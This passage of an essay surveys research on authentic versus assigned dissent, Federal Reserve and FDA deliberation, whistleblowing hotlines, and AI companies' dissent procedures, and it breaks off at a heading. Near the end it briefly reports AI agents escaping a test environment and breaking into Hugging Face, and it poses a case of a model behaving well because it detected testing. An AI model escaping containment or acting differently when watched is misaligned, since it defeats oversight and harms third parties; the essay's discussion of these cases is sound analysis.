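The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared real and assigned dissent in two experiments published in 2001. She describes them in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In one experiment, groups of four sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Everyone favored a low sum. The participants didn't know that all the messages they read were scripted. Some saw three people agree with them. For others, one of the three argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

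Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a seemingly sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons they had been right.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports the other experiment, which used a management problem to compare a seemingly sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority, knew that the advocate believed the assigned argument, or did not know the advocate's view. These differences had no effect. Only the seemingly sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones.

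Ball was in the same situation as the advocate who believed the argument. If the result holds outside the laboratory, Johnson's advisers may have weakened Ball's case just by giving him the role of advocate.

In the management experiment, even the "authentic" dissenter was an accomplice of the experimenters typing from a script. This was good design because only the audience's belief about the speaker varied. But it removed the other advantage of real dissenters, which is that they often object because they have noticed something. An engineer who knows that a test ran at 60 percent of full flow will probably make a better argument than a colleague told to find fault with the report. The experiments may therefore understate the value of well-informed dissent.

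Nemeth's experiments also did not measure the most important outcome, whether decisions were correct. She counted thoughts and solutions, and as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out, more creative solutions are not necessarily better. Her 2018 account gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects, so it supports a claim about which kind of dissent did better, but not by how much.

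Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, recruited 201 employees and managers and measured whether groups of three looked mainly for information that supported the option they preferred. Some groups really disagreed, some used a devil's advocate, some had both and some had neither. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information, partly because it affected how confident the groups were.

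### What appointed critics achieve

Earlier research had been more favorable to appointed critics. In 1990 Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also offer a rival plan. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research found both techniques better than expert advice without built-in conflict.

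Most of the apparent contradiction between Schwenk and Nemeth comes from their different comparisons. Schwenk compared an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an appointed critic with a sincere one. An appointed critic could easily be better than none but less useful than a sincere one.

Some disagreement remains, since Nemeth's devil's advocates seem to have done little good. This may be because they only added a few scripted comments to a conversation, while a formal devil's advocate procedure sets aside time for objections and makes the group answer them. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that this structure could explain some of the procedure's benefit.

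Nemeth makes an exception for assigned criticism that takes serious work. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she praises a company that, after deciding to buy a stock, requires a memo arguing that the decision is wrong. The memo takes several days to write, and its author has to defend it under questioning. Nemeth describes this as "like a clone of authentic dissent." The exception is relevant to safety-critical organizations because their red teams are usually more like the memo than like ten minutes of role-play.

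The two kinds of dissent may also work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008) found that groups were less inclined to put more money into a losing course of action when their members really disagreed and they also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps having a devil's advocate gives people who already have doubts an excuse to voice them.

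Real disagreement has drawbacks too. De Dreu and Weingart say its benefits break down quickly as conflict intensifies. Investigators heard about shouting in the Starliner meetings, which was probably well past the point where disagreement helps. Appointing a critic is appealing largely because it is less likely to start a personal quarrel.

### AI systems as appointed critics

An AI system can serve as an inexpensive devil's advocate, and it has no career to protect. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave a hidden-profile hiring task to 138 groups of three. In two thirds of the groups, an AI system followed the online chat, summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when people seemed to be agreeing too fast. It did not know the candidates' ratings. Without the AI system, 15 of 46 groups (33 percent)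 unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 52 of 92 groups (57 percent) with it.

This is a large improvement, but it's unclear how much came from the devil's advocate, because the AI did all three jobs at once. The groups with AI also sent roughly 60 percent more messages expressing agreement and were much more likely to vote unanimously. Only unanimous groups could count as correct, so part of the gain may have come from helping people agree. The members' information also pointed to different candidates from the start, so these groups probably had some real disagreement for the AI to work with. In an earlier study by Alsobay and colleagues, an AI facilitator got people to share more information but didn't reliably improve their decisions.

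Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, assigned 96 people to 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and steered the juniors toward a different choice. When an AI posted its own counterarguments, the juniors were more satisfied and felt less alone, but the decisions hardly changed. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reported much the same pattern.

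In another version, the junior could send an objection privately to the AI, which rephrased it and posted it as its own. Juniors' average rating for psychological safety fell to 3.17, from 4.25 without any AI, although the researchers had expected this version to make them feel safer. Some juniors saw their arguments go unanswered. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

This fits Nemeth's findings rather well. The AI had made a person's objection look like assigned dissent, and at least some listeners gave it less weight. The comparison isn't exact, since the juniors' opinions came partly from their assigned roles, and they also found the system distracting.

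Replacing the whole committee with AI agents would not necessarily help. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gave groups of AI agents hidden-profile tasks. According to *Consilience* (2026), the benchmark has 65 tasks, and agents based on 15 models persistently failed to combine what they knew. Today's models are stronger, but general reasoning ability did not reliably predict success in those tests.

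### From short tasks to careers

It is unclear how far these results apply to an engineer who needs the job and has a difficult boss. Not all the participants were students. Besides the 2002 study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-rising middle managers. But laboratory participants rarely risk anything by disagreeing, and they rarely have a deadline or a budget that depends on the outcome.

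Both differences probably make real dissent less effective at work than in the laboratory. Most of the employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed had kept quiet about something important, and an opinion that nobody voices cannot improve a decision. Managers are also harder to persuade when they have already promised a launch date. An appointed critic has permission to speak, which is a bigger advantage in an organization where employees are afraid to speak up than in a group of students.

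The hidden-profile task also resembles only some real failures. It is a fair model of the night before the Challenger launch, when the officials who made the final decision never learned of the engineers' objection. President Bush, however, used Iraq's aluminum tubes in his case for war even though his summary mentioned the dissent about them, so the task is a poor model of that dispute. More discussion helps when people lack facts, but much less when they already know them and prefer another conclusion.

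The advantage of sincerity should also depend on what the critic produces. If a red team runs the valve at full flow and it sticks, it won't matter whether the team expected it to. If the dispute is about how far to trust an extrapolation, listeners have to rely more on the critic's judgment, so it matters whether the critic believes the objection. An organization can therefore have some confidence in appointing people to run tests and look for faults, but it has much less reason to think an appointed critic can replace an experienced engineer's honest doubt.

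None of the experiments described here compared how many correct decisions people made with real critics and with appointed ones on the same task. Real dissent is probably better on present evidence, particularly at making people look for information they would rather not find. The size of the advantage among experts is unknown.

### A field study that could settle it

A regulator that reviews hundreds of technical documents a year could test whether real dissent improves decisions more than assigned dissent. Researchers would plant two errors in each draft and remove them before anyone issued it. Several qualified reviewers would read the draft and privately record whether they would approve it. If some objected and others did not, researchers would randomly assign the draft to one of three panels: only reviewers who approved it, the same kind of panel with one member told to attack the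 draft, or reviewers who approved it plus one who had objected. The assigned critic would get several days and full access to the data to make the comparison fair.

Planting two errors would separate the two advantages of real dissent. If the panel corrects an error that the objector privately noticed, it has listened to her. If it also finds the error she missed, her disagreement has probably made her colleagues look harder, as disagreement did for the students choosing a pilot.

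The study would have to be large. If panels with an appointed critic found the second error in 50 percent of drafts and panels with a real objector found it in 65 percent, researchers would need about 170 drafts for each kind of panel to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The NRC's ten or so formal objections a year are too few, but its ordinary reviews might supply enough. The researchers should also compare the performance appraisals of real objectors and appointed critics over the next few years, because a method that finds more errors will not last if it harms the careers of the people who find them.

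## What anonymity and publicity do to candour and public trust

Sincere objectors are probably more useful than appointed ones, but they have more to lose. An organization can protect them by keeping their arguments private or by letting them object anonymously. But outsiders can't judge arguments they never see, and colleagues can't easily question someone whose name they don't know. The best evidence on privacy comes from the committee that sets US interest rates.

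### The transcripts the Federal Reserve kept

Nineteen people take part in the Federal Open Market Committee's discussions: the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and the presidents of the 12 regional banks. Only 12 of them vote at any one meeting. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. They typed up nearly every word and filed the typescripts before reusing the tapes, but participants believed that no other record survived once the minutes were out.

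Most members of the Federal Open Market Committee learned in October 1993 that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings. Congress was then pressing the Fed to be more open, and the Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. It later extended the policy to new ones. Chairman Alan Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements." Because the change surprised most members, researchers can compare what the same people said before and after they knew outsiders would read their words.

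Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to code whether each member spoke against the interest rate Greenspan proposed. Greenspan made his proposal before asking for the others' views, so they could accept or reject it. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree aloud, even allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. As Meade and Stasavage expected, members' formal votes, which the Fed had always published, did not change. The objections that disappeared were therefore probably mild and came from members who would have voted with Greenspan anyway.

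Such objections had been fairly common. According to the corrected figures for Meade (2005), *The FOMC*, voting members spoke against Greenspan's proposed rate 11.8 percent of the time but cast only 7.5 percent of official votes against the policy. Nonvoting members spoke against it 19.3 percent of the time. People may speak more freely when they don't have to vote afterward, which would support the worry that power makes objectors less candid. But the two groups also differ in other ways, since governors always vote and tend to disagree with the chairman less than bank presidents do.

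### More preparation and more conformity

Publicity could also help, because people who expect outsiders to read their words may prepare more. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) looked for both effects in transcripts of 149 meetings, about 5.5 million words in total. Their main tests covered the four years on either side of the change. They counted words, questions and numbers, and measured what each member talked about with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together.

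They also separated each meeting's discussion of the economy from its policy discussion. Members spend weeks preparing for the economic discussion, but in the policy discussion they have to react to the chairman's proposal, so conformity is more likely to show up there.

Average changes after 1993 could have other causes, such as the business cycle. The Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Outsiders know less about newcomers, so a published transcript should affect newcomers' reputations more. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, once said that a "young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more moderately.

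The comparison uses the equation *y = m + t + bE + cTE*. The behavior being studied, such as how many numbers a member quotes, is *y*; *m* is a constant for each member, *t* is a constant for each meeting, and *E* is the member's years of experience at the Fed. *T* is 1 after the change and 0 before it, so *c* measures how much the effect of experience changed once members knew about the transcripts. For numbers quoted in the economic discussion, *c* was −0.21. This means that if one member had 20 years' less experience than another, the number they quoted rose by about four (20 × 0.21) relative to the other member's, about half the earlier average of 8.3.

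The table gives changes as percentages of the average before November 1993. The last two columns show how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years of experience.

| Behavior | All members, economic discussion | All members, policy discussion | Newcomers relative to veterans, economic discussion | Newcomers relative to veterans, policy discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |
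| Questions asked | No clear change | −29% | No clear change | −52% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −16% | No clear change | −34% |

Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics in the economic discussion, which is consistent with their having prepared more. In the policy discussion they covered a narrower range and used less of the language that usually accompanies disagreement. The change in language was small, a 3.5 percent rise in the estimated probability of not dissenting. When Hansen and colleagues applied their method to Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded measure of dissent, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The evidence for better preparation is therefore stronger than the evidence that newcomers in particular began to dissent less.

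To weigh the gain from preparation against the loss from conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by whether others later took up the topics that member had raised. Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 percent relative to veterans', depending on the measure. They concluded that the gain was at least as large as the loss. But topics carry over from one meeting to the next, so a newcomer who merely talks about the same things as everyone else could also look influential.

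The newest study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), comes closer to testing whether publicity improved the advice. It examined 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Publicity reduced governors' disagreement with the chair by about ten percentage points, from 29 percent, and presidents' by about four. Yet the study's statistical model implies that members made correct recommendations more often overall under publicity, improving in recessions but doing worse in booms. Members who wanted to look competent and impartial suppressed their personal leanings toward high or low interest rates, so some of the lost disagreement was probably bias.

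This evidence is weaker than a check against known answers, because the right policy is itself an estimate from the model. But it makes the usual reading of 1993, that publicity simply silenced useful dissent, hard to defend.

Members may also have moved some of their disagreement outside the meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that the chairman used to visit each governor beforehand to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues found that their results got stronger when they left out the governors, so such visits probably don't explain the changes they measured. Other organizations have fewer rules about private meetings, and an engineer who says nothing in a recorded review may already have argued with the chair privately.

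It is also unclear how much the lost objections would have changed. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the committee's decision almost fully reflects the chair's preferred rate change, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. Meyer thought arguments often influenced the decision one meeting later, which a comparison of views and decisions on the same day would miss.

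### Who votes first

Greenspan's habit of speaking first may also have discouraged dissent, but he spoke first both before and after 1993, so the Fed studies can't isolate its effect. The FDA's outside advisory committees are a better test of what happens when people hear others' verdicts before giving their own.

Until August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud, one after another, and explained their votes in turn. The FDA worried that later voters would follow earlier ones, so members now vote at the same time by pressing buttons. Their votes stay secret for a few minutes until the tally is complete, when each member publicly reveals and explains their vote.

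Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate how often members had followed earlier votes. About half were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. About 9 percent of the votes cast in sequence did so, or roughly one vote per question on a committee of 12.

The effect on discussion may matter more. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from 45 to 26 percent, or to 32 percent after adjusting for differences in committees and products. More than half of the adjusted drop was associated with broader discussion before the vote. Members directed more of their questions to one another and shared speaking time more equally, probably because a cardiologist who can't see the statistician's vote before voting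 has to learn the statistician's view during the discussion.

Recommendations seem to have improved as well. Companies later withdrew 6 of the 70 drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved before the change, and 5 of the 145 from after it. Of the drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent safety notice, 14 of 43 from before the change later received one, compared with 6 of 68 from after it. Problems with newer drugs have had less time to emerge. The drop in warnings remained after adjusting for this, but there were too few withdrawals to be sure of a difference. All the committees switched on the same day, so there is no comparison group, and something else that changed around 2007 could account for part of the improvement.

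*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, an older study of one FDA device panel, found that members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, whether the panel voted in sequence or all at once. This complicates the idea that later voters follow earlier ones. But the study included only votes that had a minority, so it would have excluded any vote that became unanimous because later voters followed earlier ones.

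Any review panel could easily have its members give their verdicts at the same time. In the valve case, each engineer could write down whether the test supports the claim about full flow before hearing the chair's opinion. The chair would then learn how many people had doubts, including those who might have kept quiet after hearing two senior colleagues approve the report.

### Reports without a name

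Anonymity conceals who raised an objection but not the objection itself. Most of the evidence on its effects comes from corporate hotlines, which public companies in the United States have had to provide since 2002. These hotlines mainly receive complaints about misconduct, so the evidence is an imperfect guide to technical dissent.

Managers often judge anonymous reports by the share that investigators confirm, which can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives 100 signed reports and confirms 50. It then starts accepting anonymous reports, receives another 100 that way and confirms 30. The overall share falls from 50 to 40 percent, but the company has found up to 30 problems it might have missed. Investigators may also fail to confirm a true anonymous report because they have nobody to ask for details. Whether the anonymous line is worthwhile depends on how many of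 those 30 people would otherwise have signed their names, and on how much work it takes to check the other 70 reports.

Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) analyzed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 US companies, using data from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems. Companies that received more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer major lawsuits. Their *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gave figures from an earlier draft. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's use of its system was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 percent less paid in settlements.

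This is good evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of a bad company, but much weaker evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Competent managers may both encourage reports and avoid getting sued, and the 2018 draft found that companies with weaker governance were less likely to be active users. On the other hand, a company with more misconduct should have more reports and more lawsuits, which would hide some of a hotline's benefit. The correlation doesn't show which bias is larger. A company with many sites could test whether hotlines prevent lawsuits by promoting its hotline heavily at randomly chosen sites and comparing later claims there with those at the other sites.

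More than half of the reports Stubben and Welch studied concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8.1 percent concerned workplace safety, so their results depend mostly on complaints unlike an engineer's doubts about a valve. Internal whistleblowing systems may also give a false impression of compliance in companies where misconduct is common, according to *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023).

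Anonymity is harder to provide for technical dissent. If only three people have read the test data, a note about the test running at 60 percent of full flow nearly identifies its author. Reviewers will also want to ask how she knows and what test would satisfy her. A trusted intermediary is a better solution, and the NRC already lets a manager file on an employee's behalf. The manager can pass questions and answers between her and the reviewers, though a careless question could still reveal who she is.

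### Whether visible disagreement costs authority

Fear of losing public trust gives institutions another reason to hide dissent. Meade suggests that some Fed members may vote for a policy they have argued against because they think many official dissents would weaken the institution. A study Meade cites found a similar pattern among US Supreme Court justices in the late 1800s, who dissented at a rate of 40 percent in private conferences but only 9 percent in published decisions.

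The Bank of England has tolerated more open disagreement than the Fed. Its policymakers dissented in 17 percent of official votes in the years after mid-1998, more than twice the Fed's rate. The bank has since published some of its transcripts, which it probably would not have done if it thought visible dissent had badly damaged it.

*The effect of FOMC votes on financial markets* (Madeira and Madeira, 2018) found that stock prices have risen after unanimous decisions and fallen after divided ones since the Fed began including votes in its press statements. This appears to support the fear that public dissent damages trust. But the dissenters usually wanted higher interest rates, and share prices tend to fall when investors expect rates to rise. Investors may have learned something about future policy without losing respect for the Fed. Share prices are also a poor measure of whether citizens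 trust a court or a scientific panel.

A survey experiment could test the fear more directly. Researchers would give randomly chosen people the same safety report, either as a unanimous finding or with a signed dissent, and ask how far they trust the panel. They should then tell some readers in each group that the majority had been wrong, and tell some readers of the "unanimous" version that the panel had hidden a dissent. Without that second step, the experiment would measure how much trust a panel loses at first by showing disagreement, but not how much it loses later if it concealed a dissent.

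Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a dissent lowers public trust by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and that hiding one lowers it by 20 points if the public finds out. Publishing then preserves more trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is above one in ten. The leaks of State Department dissent messages suggest that the real chance is not negligible.

### Which arrangement suits which stage

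This evidence favors keeping arguments private while people are having them, recording each person's position when the decision is made, and publishing objections and replies afterwards.

The case for keeping deliberations private has the weakest support. The Fed's members disagreed less once they knew outsiders would read their words, but they also prepared better, and according to the two later studies the benefits were at least as large as the harms. The FDA's committees meet in public, and their discussions still broadened when the voting changed. Hansen and colleagues found that preparation improved most clearly in the discussion that members had planned for, while conformity appeared in the one that required them to react. A sensible compromise would therefore be to publish the written analyses that panel members bring to a meeting and keep the conversation private.

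The evidence for recording independent verdicts when a decision is made is better, though it comes mainly from the FDA and has no comparison group. Members should write down their verdicts before the chair speaks, then give their names and reasons so that others can question them.

After the decision, the organization should publish the objection and the organization's answer, but not a transcript of the argument. The Fed's members changed how they spoke even though their transcripts would not be published for five years, so delaying publication does not make a transcript harmless. Where staff fear reprisal, as many objectors in the NRC's small surveys did, the published version can omit the objector's name while an inspector general keeps the signed original.

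Most of this evidence comes from people with unusual job security. Greenspan could not dismiss a bank president for disagreeing, and the FDA's advisers have careers elsewhere. A junior engineer whose supervisor writes her appraisal may need privacy more than they do, but none of these studies measured how much more.

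## How AI companies handle internal dissent now

Leading AI researchers have more job security than a junior engineer. According to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), they are so scarce that a few have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and many openly criticize their employers on social media. But AI companies' formal procedures for dissent are much less extensive than those of the NRC or NASA. The companies' published rules deal mainly with people who break a policy, and most of the objections that became public in 2026 did so through open letters, resignations or anonymous sources.

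A hypothetical researcher at an AI company reads a draft report concluding that a new model is very unlikely to sabotage the company's work. The conclusion is based on tests in which the model behaved well, but she thinks the model had detected that it was being tested, so its good behavior is weak evidence. Nobody has broken a rule, and her colleagues have seen the same results and honestly judge them differently.

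### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version that took effect on July 8 lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can send a report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

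The company promises to investigate reports promptly, document its findings and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. Every quarter it updates the board on these reports, including those it could not confirm. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public. A companion policy that Anthropic (2026) posted in March lets employees ask informally whether something would count as a violation.

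None of this helps the researcher, because an overconfident conclusion is not a breach. She has a better chance with the procedure for risk reports. Anthropic publishes these every three to six months to explain the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. In-house experts draft the report, and the company asks other staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors.

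The two executives have the power to decide, with one exception. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must approve the report.

The researcher's objection would therefore reach the top of the company in writing, much as an NRC objection form goes to the commissioners with the document it concerns. But nobody has to answer or publish it, and the policy does not specify whether the board sees her own words or a summary. Her sign-off is not needed, but the Responsible Scaling Officer's is. The policy does not require that officer to work outside the chain of command of the people who build the models, whereas NASA's technical authorities work outside the project.

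Outside reviewers have stronger rights than employees. A reviewer gets a version of the report with very few redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer must state whether they disagree with any key claim and, if so, why. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve their selection. They have to protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them. Their public comments come close to a published minority opinion, though Anthropic has no duty to reply.

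The weakness is that a full review is required only if a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and its public version omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review, but that review may be private.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI assesses severe risks under its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff examines the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can reject that advice. A board committee on safety and security oversees them, and the board can reverse their decision. OpenAI documents the group's recommendation and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The researcher could therefore learn why the group accepted the sabotage tests, but the framework doesn't entitle her to a reply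 or require the group to record a minority view among its members.

The board's role matters because a nonprofit foundation still has a say in how OpenAI runs its business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the company's restructuring, says the nonprofit kept total control only over the narrow area of safety and security. A dissenter who reached the board would, in principle, be writing to people who are supposed to put the mission ahead of profit.

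OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026 (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI also has a Raising Concerns Policy, which lists AI safety violations as one type of misconduct, alongside harassment and conflicts of interest. OpenAI defines such a violation as breaking a law or intentionally breaking a company policy, so an honest misjudgment would not qualify. Employees have been able to report anonymously through a hotline since April 2024. According to OpenAI, its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle possible violations. These teams are well placed to find out whether somebody broke a rule, but they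 have no special ability to judge whether a model detected that it was being tested.

Google DeepMind has published less about how it handles dissent. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework leave the approval of safety measures to internal governance bodies and contain no procedure for a reviewer who disagrees. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, called OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier company, and noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs. Anthropic's was also private when the company answered a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), but it has since published one. Google DeepMind may have a good internal procedure for dissent, but outsiders can't check it.

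The table shows what the published rules promise someone who disagrees with a judgment and does not allege a breach.

| Company | Is the disagreement recorded? | Must anyone answer it? | Is it published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, if it is part of the internal feedback on a risk report | No | Only if an outside reviewer makes it in a public review |
| OpenAI | The advisory group's reasoning is, but there is no rule for individual objections | No | No |
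| Google DeepMind | No published rule | No published rule | No published rule |

By the standard of the NRC's rules, the missing piece at all three is the written answer.

### The case for a route outside

Employees who doubt that their company will listen have asked for the right to raise concerns outside it. In May 2024, after a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the clauses in its exit agreements that barred former employees from criticizing it. Staff had feared losing valuable shares if they refused to sign. NBC Los Angeles quoted the company's statement that it had never taken back vested shares and was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner.

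About two weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal. TechRepublic summarized their four demands: an end to non-disparagement agreements; an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company, regulators and independent organizations; a culture of open criticism that still protected trade secrets; and no retaliation against people who went public with confidential information about risks only after other routes had failed.

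One signer, Jacob Hilton, gave OpenAI credit for dropping the clauses but said employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" (The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*). That summer, whistleblowers accused the company of barring staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*).

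California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of the letter's main complaint. It protects certain employees who report a reasonable belief that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an employee who reports a breach of the framework may be reporting a breach of the law.

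Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it on the investigation and any action taken. This is the closest AI law comes to giving employees a right to a reply, although the updates need not address the employee's reasons.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models may have no protection. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The hypothetical researcher probably has the right kind of job, but she would have to argue that an unreliable test creates a specific and substantial danger. The law's list of who can receive disclosures also omits journalists and independent evaluators.

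The European Union has protected whistleblowers under a general directive since 2021, and in August 2026 that protection was due to extend to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Employers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects people who go public if earlier reports brought no appropriate action, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. It allows more kinds of disclosure than SB 53 but on a narrower subject, because the report must concern a breach of the law. It may also be of little use to people who work in San Francisco.

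Both laws make it safer to report a danger or a breach, but neither requires a company to explain why it disagrees with one of its own experts.

### Protests and pauses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development deliberately. The signers included 394 people from OpenAI, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The letter showed that an impressive number of insiders were worried, but it was addressed to a government and did not object to a particular decision, so no manager had anything specific to answer.

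The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18 the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, according to *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* in Hürriyet Daily News.

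This pause has not been documented as a success for internal dissent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the background as the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) also links the pause to the escape. 杨's Chinese-language report, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the pause to an accumulation of research findings and said no single event was decisive. Employees produced those findings, but they did not necessarily have to overcome resistance from their managers.

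The Chinese report also says that OpenAI already had tools that could detect what a model intended to do, but did not use them in the test that led to the break-in. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated the model. A colleague who thought at the time that the company was underestimating it could have objected to one line in the test plan, and the NRC's procedure handles that kind of objection well.

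On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not accuse either of faking it. He also thought that people who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

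Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed the next day. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Several other Anthropic employees endorsed Coxon's concerns, Curi reported.

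It is hard to imagine more candid dissent from a manager who still has his job, and it required no formal procedure. At the State Department, by contrast, most protections for dissenters apply only if they keep quiet in public. The effect on decisions is less clear. Within days, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, said this followed resignations, warnings from former researchers, and new disclosures about AI agents escaping their test environments. Any of these could have been enough to prompt Altman's statement.

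Researchers' influence on company politics has been easier to trace. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, canceled plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticized, and employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward supporting some of it. OpenAI responded that it bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology. These researchers can easily find work elsewhere, so the company risks losing them if it ignores their complaints. Most diplomats and reactor engineers lack that leverage, and less sought-after staff at AI companies may lack it too.

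### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

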